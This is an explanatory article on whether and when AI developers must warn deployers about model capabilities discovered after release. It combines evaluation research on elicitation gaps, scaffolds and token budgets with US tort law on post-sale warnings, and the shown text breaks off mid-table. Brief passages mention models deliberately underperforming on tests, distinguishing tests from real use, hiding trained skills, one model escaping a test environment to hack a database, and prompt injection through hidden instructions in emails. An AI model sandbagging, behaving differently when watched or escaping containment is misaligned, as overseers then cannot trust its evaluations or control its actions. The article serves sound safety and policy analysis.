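# The duty of AI developers to warn deployers about capabilities found after release

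## How a capability can be found after a model is released

AI developers that have released a general model have a duty, partly legal and partly a matter of good practice, to warn deployers, the businesses building on the model, when they discover or suspect that it can do something they did not know about at release. No developer can test a general model completely. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) noted that some capabilities come to light long after deployment. By then the model may be in use in healthcare, finance or education. How far the law requires a warning is unsettled.

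### General models and how they reach people

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Until recently, the commercially important models were narrow. A narrow model might drive a car or diagnose diseases, to use the legal scholar Ramakrishnan's examples in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but never both. A general model is trained on broad data, and people can put it to many uses its developer did not choose. Lawyers often call it a foundation model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term general-purpose AI.

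Developers can be surprised by what a general model can do because they do not write its rules by hand, as programmers do with ordinary software. The model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. A training program gives the model a fragment of text, such as the first five words of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After repeating this across much of the text on the internet, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. No one specifies everything the model will be able to do, so the developer has to find that out by testing.

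The developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is a business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a shop that runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Other writers call many deployers "downstream developers" or "operators". The end user is the person who uses or is served by what the deployer has built. Deployers seldom use a model on its own. They use what *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI system, meaning one or more models joined to other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. These parts often include a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

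Models reach deployers in two main ways. Most of the leading developers keep the weights on their own or rented computers and sell access through an API, an internet connection that lets the deployer's software send requests and receive answers. Because the developer handles every request, it can look for suspicious use, alter the model or cut a customer off. It also knows whom it is billing, which makes a warning easy to send.

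Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, copy and modify them. These developers cannot recall the model or correct copies already in circulation, and they may not know who has them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), responsibility for checking who the customers are and monitoring what they do shifts to the platforms that distribute the model and to the deployers themselves. A warning about published weights therefore has to be public to reach everyone it concerns.

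Under either arrangement, thousands of products may depend on a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a fault in such a model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that developers find it hard to track them all. So a developer that knows its model well may still know very little about what a given customer has connected it to.

### Capability, propensity and defect

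A capability is something a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a capability includes how competently the model does it "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same weights can fail at a task with one attempt and no tools, but succeed with a hundred attempts and a web browser. Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools, computing power and further training that bring out what a model can do.

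A test records how a model behaved under one kind of elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that fails a test may still be competent, so tests before release can miss a good deal, including latent capabilities. A latent capability is something a released model can do, given the right prompts, tools or further training, that its developer had not established at release.

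Propensity is how readily a model does something unprompted, or, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally puts it, what the model tends to do. A model may be able to write a working attack on a company's network but never write one unless asked. A deployer worried about capability will want to restrict who can give the model instructions and which tools it can reach, while one worried about propensity also has to watch what the model does when well-meaning staff use it. Developers are better placed to warn about capabilities than about propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured capabilities, and that the usual measures of propensity are only aggregates of a bias or tendency.

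A latent capability also differs from a defect, which is a failure to work as the maker intended or as people could reasonably expect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the most capable models, contains an example of each. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, which was a defect. Users also found that language models solve more problems when the prompt simply tells them to reason step by step. This was a latent capability, since nothing had gone wrong and the models could do more than people had thought.

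What a developer can offer along with its warning depends on whether it has found a defect or a capability. It can try to repair a defect, but a skill at finding security holes in computer networks is harder to deal with, because a hospital's own security staff may want the same skill that an attacker would use. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that nearly every attempt to block harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. A model can also be dangerous without being faulty, so a deployer cannot assume that a model has no dangerous capabilities because it runs smoothly.

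### Four ways of finding out

Developers keep testing models after release, partly because they cannot finish beforehand. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls it nearly impossible to test exhaustively for everything a general model might do well. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways to elicit a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. Developers also use their models to speed up their own research, and staff may discover an ability that the formal tests missed. Developers can act most easily on discoveries they make themselves, because they know which version they tested, which tools they supplied and how many attempts they allowed.

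Deployers, academic researchers, and members of the public seeking the rewards that several developers pay for reported vulnerabilities also send in reports. These outsiders outnumber the company's own testers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, once said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

But an outside report can be hard to interpret, and some developers do little to encourage one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Six had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking or barred competitive uses in ways that might discourage independent testing. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to trace an answer from the live service back to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. Part of the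 difficulty is that a product name can stay the same when the model changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 for several successive versions. A researcher with an alarming result may have tested a version that the developer has since replaced, and a deployer who hears of the result may not be able to tell whether it applies to the current one.

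A released model can become more capable without being changed, because techniques for using it improve. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares the model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with the tools she has. A language model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples does much better than the same model without them. Extra computing power during use has a similar effect, since it lets a model work on a problem for longer before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this and to better training after the initial stage. One published technique can therefore make many released models more capable, including models whose developers had no part in it. A deployer can also make a model more capable without noticing, by adding a tool to its own product.

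An improvement of that kind is easy to confuse with an update, because both can leave the weights unchanged. Developers often alter a live service by changing its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the amount of computation allowed for each answer. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update when it materially affects users and the developer does not disclose it. A developer knows what it changed in its own service and when, but a technique invented elsewhere may be in use for weeks before the developer tries it on its own model.

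Sometimes a developer has reason to suspect a capability but no proof. A newer model in the same family may have passed a test that the older one failed, or a rival's similar model may have turned out to have the capability. Low test scores do not always remove the suspicion. Models have deliberately underperformed on tests in some experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Developers sometimes act on suspicion alone. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

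Deciding whether to *warn* on suspicion is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may do harm if they act on thin evidence and may leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. A developer with an unconfirmed suspicion faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Its customers may stop reading its warnings if it sends one for every suspicion, but if it waits for proof, that proof may first come from an incident.

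### What a tort is

Much of the argument about such warnings draws on tort law. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges have made most of this law case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes its central rule as a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. Breaching that duty is negligence. A company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract between them, so a patient who has never heard of a developer could in principle sue it.

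For some activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, the law imposes strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if it took all due care. Special rules also apply to products, but it is unsettled in the United States whether an AI model counts as one. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved this question even for ordinary software. He regards negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

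Failure to warn is a ground of liability for harm that an adequate warning would have prevented. Suppose a manufacturer knows that its heater catches fire when someone drapes a towel over it, but doesn't tell buyers. A buyer whose kitchen burns down this way can argue that the manufacturer gave no adequate warning and that one would have prevented the fire. If the manufacturer learns of the danger only after the heater is in the buyer's home, courts apply separate tests to decide whether it must go back and warn the buyer.

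*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses the separate question of whether an AI company must alert the police to a dangerous user. That duty would depend on what the company knows about a person, while the duty to warn deployers depends on what it knows about its model.

### The hospital group

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer sells access to a general model to 20,000 businesses. One of them, a hospital group, has built an assistant that staff use to look things up and that can read the group's internal records. Before release, the developer tested whether the model could break into computer networks set up for the purpose. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, and the developer included that figure in its system card, the published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Five months later, the developer's researchers repeat the test with longer runs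 and a new set of tools, and the model succeeds in 35% of attempts, although its weights have not changed.

The example's subject, at least, is realistic. Ramakrishnan reports that an OpenAI model recently escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

The jump is larger than it looks because an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds rises from about 12% (1 − 0.96³) at the old rate to about 73% (1 − 0.65³) at the new one.

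Still, neither figure describes the hospital's assistant. The researchers told the model to break in, so the result measures its ability to do so and doesn't show how often the assistant would try unasked. They also gave it tools that the hospital may not have connected. If the assistant can only read records and answer questions, the danger may be slight. If the hospital's technicians plan to let it run programs next month, they would want to know about the 35% first. The result would also matter to them if the assistant reads letters or emails from outside, since an attacker can get the model to follow instructions hidden in a message that looks harmless to a person.

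The developer cannot sort these cases out alone, because it does not know what each of its 20,000 customers has connected the model to. It could write to all of them, but a notice sent to that many businesses is close to a public announcement, and some readers may learn from it that the model is worth misusing.

The developer has to decide what to tell the hospital group and when. It could send only the 35% figure, send the figure with the tools and running time that produced it, or just tell the group to keep the assistant away from certain systems. It could write on the day of the first surprising run, after a repeat has confirmed the result, or once it has a safeguard to offer. If the figure had come from a stranger's email or had been one engineer's hunch, the developer would also have to decide whether to write at all.

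## How far tests understate what a model can do

If a model solves seven of twenty programming problems in a test, its developer knows that it can solve at least seven. With better elicitation, the model might also solve some of the other thirteen. Evaluators therefore treat a test score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a developer's evaluation finds only the capabilities that its own prompts, scaffold and training budget brought out, and that an outsider may bring out more. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's capabilities as a region whose boundary nobody has fully mapped. Everything testers have seen the model do lies inside that region, and better elicitation enlarges the part they have seen.

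### The gap and why it grows

The elicitation gap is the best score that any available method would get from a model, minus the score that the tester's own method got. Write *w* for the weights, *e*₀ for the tester's method, *E*(*t*) for the set of all methods available at time *t*, and *S*(*w*, *e*) for the score that method *e* gets. Then:

gap(*t*) = [ the maximum of *S*(*w*, *e*) over all *e* in *E*(*t*) ] − *S*(*w*, *e*₀)

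The gap between a model's test score and the highest score that known methods can get from it changes over time only because the set of methods changes. Each newly published prompt or scaffold adds to that set, and the old methods remain available, so the highest score cannot fall. The gap therefore stays the same or grows, even if nobody changes the weights. In the hypothetical hospital case, it was at least 31 percentage points after five months (35% minus 4%).

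The words "at least" are needed because nobody can try every method, so the first term of the formula is never fully known. That term also depends on whose methods count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests with a lot of computing power show what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while cheap tests show what people with less money could. A method can therefore come within an attacker's reach just because computing gets cheaper.

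In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model and estimated how much more computing power in the original training would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques, it would have taken more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Techniques that involved further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers ran no new experiments, and the models they covered were much weaker than today's.

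### Prompts and tools

Prompts are the easiest thing to change in a test, and a poor one can end the test early. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports that GPT-5 often finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user when run in OpenAI's coding scaffold. The researcher who ran the tests guessed that a prompt encouraging the agents not to give up early would make them perform moderately better.

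A model's settings also affect its score. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) left this mode off for all five models tested because it made costs hard to predict. This kept the comparison fair, but all five probably scored some way below their best.

Besides making new tasks possible, a tool can let a model check its own work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *More compute, more capability* that extra computing power helps most where an agent can run its code or try out an attack and see whether it worked. It helps little where such feedback is weak or missing. So a developer that tests a model without tools may also underestimate how much extra computing power would help.

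### Scaffolds

Scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses, differ in what they show the model, which tools they offer and when they stop it. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentFlow, a program that improves scaffolds automatically. It runs a model in a scaffold, uses signals from the software under test to work out which part caused a failure, rewrites that part and tries again. The study also provides the widest reported spread in scores between scaffolds. According to Riegler and colleagues' account of it, one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. AgentFlow's own scaffold reached 84.3% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

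The bottom of that range depends on the weakest scaffold anyone entered in the public ranking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found narrower ranges on the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, and GPT-5 between 33.9% and 49.6%. A developer should care most about the gap between the score from its own scaffold and the score from the best one. The 58.0% came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, so a developer that tested only with it would have measured a score 26 points below AgentFlow's.

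These comparisons are between different teams' entries, which may have differed in more than their scaffolds. Starace ran a controlled test in which five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan before acting.

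On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, and the results went against this. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gain.

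Automated search is producing new scaffolds. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a system that generates scaffolds, scores them and refines the promising ones. Across six benchmarks, its scaffolds scored an average of 10.89 points higher than a plain one, but only 3.95 points higher than those from an earlier automated method. The search needs tasks that a computer can grade, so it suits programming and hacking better than, say, medical advice.

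Some careful comparisons have found almost no difference between scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. A METR researcher compared the organization's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the two companies had put a lot of work into. Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of repeated resamplings of the results, and Codex did so in 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that only the largest difference between any two scaffolds was statistically clear.

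These findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a bad scaffold with a competent one. *HarnessFlow*'s two averages support this explanation, and METR's scaffolds were already competent. Still, a developer cannot know whether its scaffold is competent for a given task until it has tried others.

### More attempts and more computing

Testers usually limit how much a model may do on each task, often by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much capability tests miss because of those limits. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, raised the token limits far above the starting level of most tests, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right. The gains below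 are averages in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a higher limit, which is in that benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual token limit | Limit tested | Gain from higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
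| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The software benchmarks gained little from a higher limit partly because their usual limits are already generous. When AISI started from a limit of 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its usual limit is tiny and was raised more than 600-fold. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of uncertainty is nearly as large as the gain (11.7 ± 11.0).

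The largest effects appear in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last. Even so, a run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

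*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This change required no technical skill from the person running the model.

The gap is also wider for newer models, because they make better use of a large token budget. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. A developer that keeps last year's limit so that it can compare its new model with the old one may therefore understate the new model's abilities more than it understated the old one's.

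Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its test results much. When a METR researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon on mostly software-related tasks barely changed. AISI cautions that its March 2026 findings come only from cybersecurity tasks and that METR's results suggest a weaker effect in some software engineering.

Several short attempts can also solve more tasks than one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Using ten short runs raised the solve rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but raised it by less than 3 points on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse.

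An average score or a small number of runs can understate what a model can do. When the US standards agency NIST tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack, the average run reached step 17, but one run in ten completed the whole attack. If the true success rate were 10%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no complete attack.

### Further training

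Fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights, so it falls slightly outside the formula above. It still belongs in the comparison because even brief fine-tuning can bring out skills the model had already acquired. Anyone who downloads published weights can fine-tune them, and some companies offer fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill, then tested how well different techniques recovered it. Because they had hidden the skill themselves, they knew in advance how much a good technique should recover. Clever prompting recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered it from the most resistant models. They concluded that testers should use further training whenever possible. Models may also underperform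 on tests without being trained to, which is another reason for developers not to rely on prompts alone.

At least one developer has a policy meant to narrow the gap between what tests show and what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's commitment to use further training, scaffolds and other tools to get the most from a model, and to extrapolate from its own effort to the resources likely misusers would have. The reviewers scored the passage 75% and wanted to know what resources the company thought misusers had and how much computing power it would spend on the extra training. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap the company has closed.

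### The same problem in published research

Developers and deployers also learn about models from academic papers, which tend to cover older models and report few of their settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers, most published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For 12,668 of these, they compared the model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150.

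The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor call this difference the publication elicitation gap. It is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. It mostly reflects differences between models, so it cannot be added to the gaps measured on a single model. Its size is uncertain because they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

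One review of papers on reasoning models found that 21.2% of those with full text available for analysis stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Performance losses from this and other test settings can compound. If nine settings each leave a model with 95% of its possible performance, and the losses are independent, it reaches 63% of that performance (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it reaches 39%. Real settings interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

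About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A hospital that reads "AI fails at diagnosis" might decide that it needs no safeguard against staff using its assistant for diagnosis, even though the researchers had tested a small, old model without tools. But Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a result isn't wrong just because the model tested was far from the frontier. The best current model might fail the same test.

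### When a test overstates the danger

A score is no longer a lower bound on what a model can do if the model saw the answers in training, which McFadyen and colleagues consider possible for FrontierMath's public problems. A scaffold may also fit the test too closely. *MetaVul* (2026), which describes another automated search for scaffolds, explains that its designers kept the final test set from the searching agent so they could tell real improvement from memorization.

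The way testers count successes can also mislead a deployer. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best answer out of as many as 999. That is a sensible way to measure what an attacker could do, since attackers can see which attempt worked, but a patient asking a chatbot about a rash can't check the answers that way. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

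Test networks are also easier targets than many real ones. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Completing such an attack shows that a model can link many steps together, but not that it could do so unnoticed inside a well-defended hospital. A warning that left out this limit would alarm people more than the evidence justifies.

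Testers can also credit a model with what its scaffold did. Suppose a model and a scaffold that includes an ordinary program for scanning software together find nine out of ten known flaws, but the scanner finds eight of them by itself. Reporting that "the model finds 90% of flaws" would credit the model with the combined result. Riegler and colleagues argue that when an evaluation is used to restrict, buy or certify a model, testers must state which component they are crediting, and that they should report the model's own contribution separately.

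*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way, such as by running out of time in an idle loop, even when the researchers changed the model. A developer that blamed the model for such a failure would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

If a danger comes mainly from the model, every deployer that uses it may need a warning. If it comes mainly from one scaffold, swapping the model for a competitor's may leave the danger in place, and whoever built the scaffold is better placed to assess it than the model's developer. Riegler and colleagues would give the builder the duty to assess the whole system, because the builder controls it and can foresee what it will do. They add that European law has no clear category for such a builder, who may be neither the model's provider nor a deployer.

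The model's contribution can rarely be separated cleanly from the scaffold's. AgentFlow's scaffold would find nothing without a capable model, and the survey of command-line results stresses that good scaffolds still depend on a model that can plan and debug. Testers can partly separate the two by keeping the scaffold and changing the model, then keeping the model and removing parts of the scaffold.

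### What a developer can say

A developer knows that its model can do something once it has seen the model do it and checked that the success was genuine. One success is enough, though it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed again. A deployer can use the information only if the developer also reports which version it tested, the scaffold and tools it used, the token limit, the number of attempts, and whether it counted the best attempt or the typical one.

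A developer has good reason to suspect that a model can do more than a test showed if the score was still rising when the test stopped. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a company's threshold for serious risk. Developers can disclose such a suspicion before they have confirmed it or ruled it out. In August 2026 OpenAI told the public about a "potential shift in capabilities" in cybersecurity, and the next month it described the tests and expert assessments it had used on the model, GPT-6 Astra.

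Ruling out a capability is much harder. If a model fails five independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%. More attempts lower it, but only for the method tested.

Outside evaluators often word their negative findings cautiously. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the company's hardest "Elite" challenges, which leaves open whether it could solve others. METR judged that further development beyond OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk on the threats it studied if trends held, but wrote that it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks". METR also disclosed that it had relied partly on OpenAI's assertions, including some about elicitation.

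A developer can say with more confidence that a model lacks a capability if several good scaffolds and some further training all failed to elicit it, and if the score stopped rising well before the token limit. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget at which a test can support such a conclusion. Even then, "we did not find it under these conditions" is more accurate than "the model cannot do it", because a method published next month may produce a different result.

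Riegler and colleagues conclude from this that developers have a limited duty. Developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. Those that sell access through an API should also keep monitoring their models, and those that publish the weights should do their elicitation testing before release.

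## When tort law requires a warning after the sale

American courts developed the duty to warn in cases about cars, helicopters and freezers, so anyone applying it to an AI developer has to argue by analogy. Most such arguments start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. A Restatement rule binds nobody until a state adopts it, and the states disagree about warnings after the sale.

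### The duty at the time of sale

Section 2(c) of the Restatement covers the ordinary duty to warn. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and it is not reasonably safe without them. A product can therefore be defective because it lacks a warning, even when every part works as designed. The seller need not warn of dangers that are obvious or widely known. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith (1998), warnings about other dangers must go to users and to anyone else a reasonable seller would expect to be able to reduce the risk. A hospital that decides what its AI assistant can access is one such party.

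The word "foreseeable" limits the duty to warn under section 2(c) to dangers the seller knew or could have known about when it sold the product. In the invented hospital case, the developer's warning at release was a system card reporting that the model broke into test networks in 4% of attempts. If the developer could have predicted that longer runs and better tools would raise that rate sharply, an injured patient's lawyer could bring an ordinary section 2(c) claim, arguing that the 4% figure alone was misleading from the start. The patient needs a separate duty to warn after the sale only if nobody could reasonably have known of the danger at release.

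It is also unclear when the sale of a model ends. A carmaker hands over its product once, and so does a developer that publishes weights. A developer that sells access supplies the model again with every request, so a court might decide that the developer owes its customers an up-to-date warning for as long as it keeps billing them.

### Two car cases

The duty to warn after the sale goes back to Justice Edwards's opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Comstock v. General Motors Corp.* (1959). Soon after introducing its 1953 Buicks, General Motors learned that a seal in the power brakes could fail and leave the driver with no brakes. The company told its dealers, sent them thousands of repair kits and paid for the work when affected cars came in, but it did not tell the owners. An assistant service manager at one dealership testified that Buick had forbidden letters to them: "It was a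 hush thing." In January 1954, an owner whose brakes had failed brought his car to that dealership. The same manager forgot about the brakes, drove the car across the garage and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock.

Edwards accepted that a jury might find that General Motors had made and tested the brakes carefully. But the company later learned of a hidden defect that endangered lives, and from then on it had to take all reasonable means to warn the buyers promptly. The court ruled that a jury should have heard the claim, but did not itself find General Motors liable.

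In *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), Judge Meyer of New York's highest court wrote that whether a company has had enough notice to owe a warning depends on how serious the danger is and how many reports have come in. His examples ranged from thousands of faulty Buick brakes to a case involving several corroded helicopter parts. In *Cover* itself, an 18-month-old Chevrolet had sped backwards across a Brooklyn street and crushed a pedestrian against a wall. A few months earlier, General Motors had told dealers in a bulletin that some cars of that model year might be slow to return to idle. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard improper evidence, and Meyer set out the law on notice for that trial.

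On this sliding scale, a few well-documented runs in which a model completes a serious attack might be enough to require a warning, while a minor fault might require one only after hundreds of complaints.

### The four conditions

Section 10 of the Restatement turned such decisions into a general rule. A seller is liable for harm to people or property if it fails to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given after the sale. A reasonable seller would give one if all four of these conditions hold:

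1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product creates a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The judge must find some evidence for every condition before a jury may consider the claim. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire checked for this evidence in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), after a man fell off the back of a golf car and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, argued that people at the speedway already knew it was dangerous to ride on the back. The court replied that the second condition depends on what a reasonable seller would assume, regardless of what the victim actually knew. Textron had put a sticker on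 the dashboard telling drivers not to carry people on the back, which suggested that it thought users needed the warning.

A system card could count against a developer in the same way. By publishing the 4% figure, the developer showed it thought customers would not otherwise know how well the model could break into networks. It would have trouble arguing that customers must have guessed the 35% figure.

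A claim can fail for lack of evidence on the second or third condition. When the family of a driver sued Ford over a fire in a 1993 Lincoln, their supporters suggested that Ford could have traced owners through vehicle identification numbers. But the jury had heard no evidence of this, and the Illinois Supreme Court counted the omission against the family. An AI developer that sells access has an address for each customer, so its ability to reach them should seldom be in dispute, though it could well be for users of published weights.

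Manufacturers fear the duty to warn after the sale because it has no time limit and can apply to products they sold decades ago. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes the professors who drafted the Restatement calling it a "monster duty". The fourth condition limits the duty by excusing a seller when the risk is too small to justify the burden of warning. Lens (2014), in *Warning*, objects that this test favours large companies. Tracing and writing to every owner costs a large manufacturer more than a small one, so courts are more likely to excuse the large one. The objection is weaker for a developer that sells access, since emailing 20,000 customers costs it little more than emailing 200.

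### What a developer should have known

Under the first condition, a seller can be liable for what it "reasonably should know". This standard, called constructive knowledge, keeps a company from escaping the duty by not looking. New Jersey's products liability statute has a similar rule. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes an earlier ruling by the state's Supreme Court that knowledge acquired after the sale, "both actual and constructive", may oblige a manufacturer to notify purchasers.

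Courts measure constructive knowledge by what an expert in the field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court presumed that asbestos manufacturers knew the scientific literature, and said that they also had to test their products. Meyer likewise expected manufacturers to keep up with the state of the art. An expert on language models now knows that longer runs and better scaffolds often raise scores, because AISI and others have published results showing this. A developer that tested its model once with a low token limit could hardly claim that a higher score was unforeseeable. It is less clear how soon a developer should test a scaffold that someone else has just published.

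The official comments on section 10 do not set out a general duty to keep testing. The drafters thought that constantly monitoring products in use would usually be too great a burden, and they expected most duties to warn to arise when new information reached the seller. They treated prescription drugs and medical devices differently because courts already required their makers to continue testing. They also wrote that any seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk may have to investigate it, especially if the risk is great.

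The last of these comments matters most to AI developers because it means a suspicion can create a duty to test before it creates a duty to warn. A letter from an outsider may be enough to raise that suspicion. In 2003, a lawyer wrote to Textron for the family of someone who had died falling off the back of a golf car, and asked the company to put a warning sticker there. A company lawyer requested more details but apparently never told anyone else at Textron. The claimants in *Jenks* used the letter as evidence of what the company knew.

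An unverified email about a model's hacking skills is weaker evidence than a death. A developer could also cite Cardozo's 1916 opinion in another Buick case, which Edwards quoted at length. That opinion required knowledge of a danger "not merely possible, but probable". However, Cardozo was writing about the duty to make a product carefully, and Meyer's sliding scale came later.

### The hospital group under section 10

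Suppose the developer has repeated its test and confirmed the 35% figure. Now suppose instead that the developer has not checked its model, but a rival's similar model has passed such a test and a stranger has emailed to say that the developer's model can pass too.

| Condition | Confirmed finding | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a substantial risk | Probably met: some of the 20,000 customers are likely to have connected the model to tools an attacker could use | Doubtful, but the developer may have to investigate |
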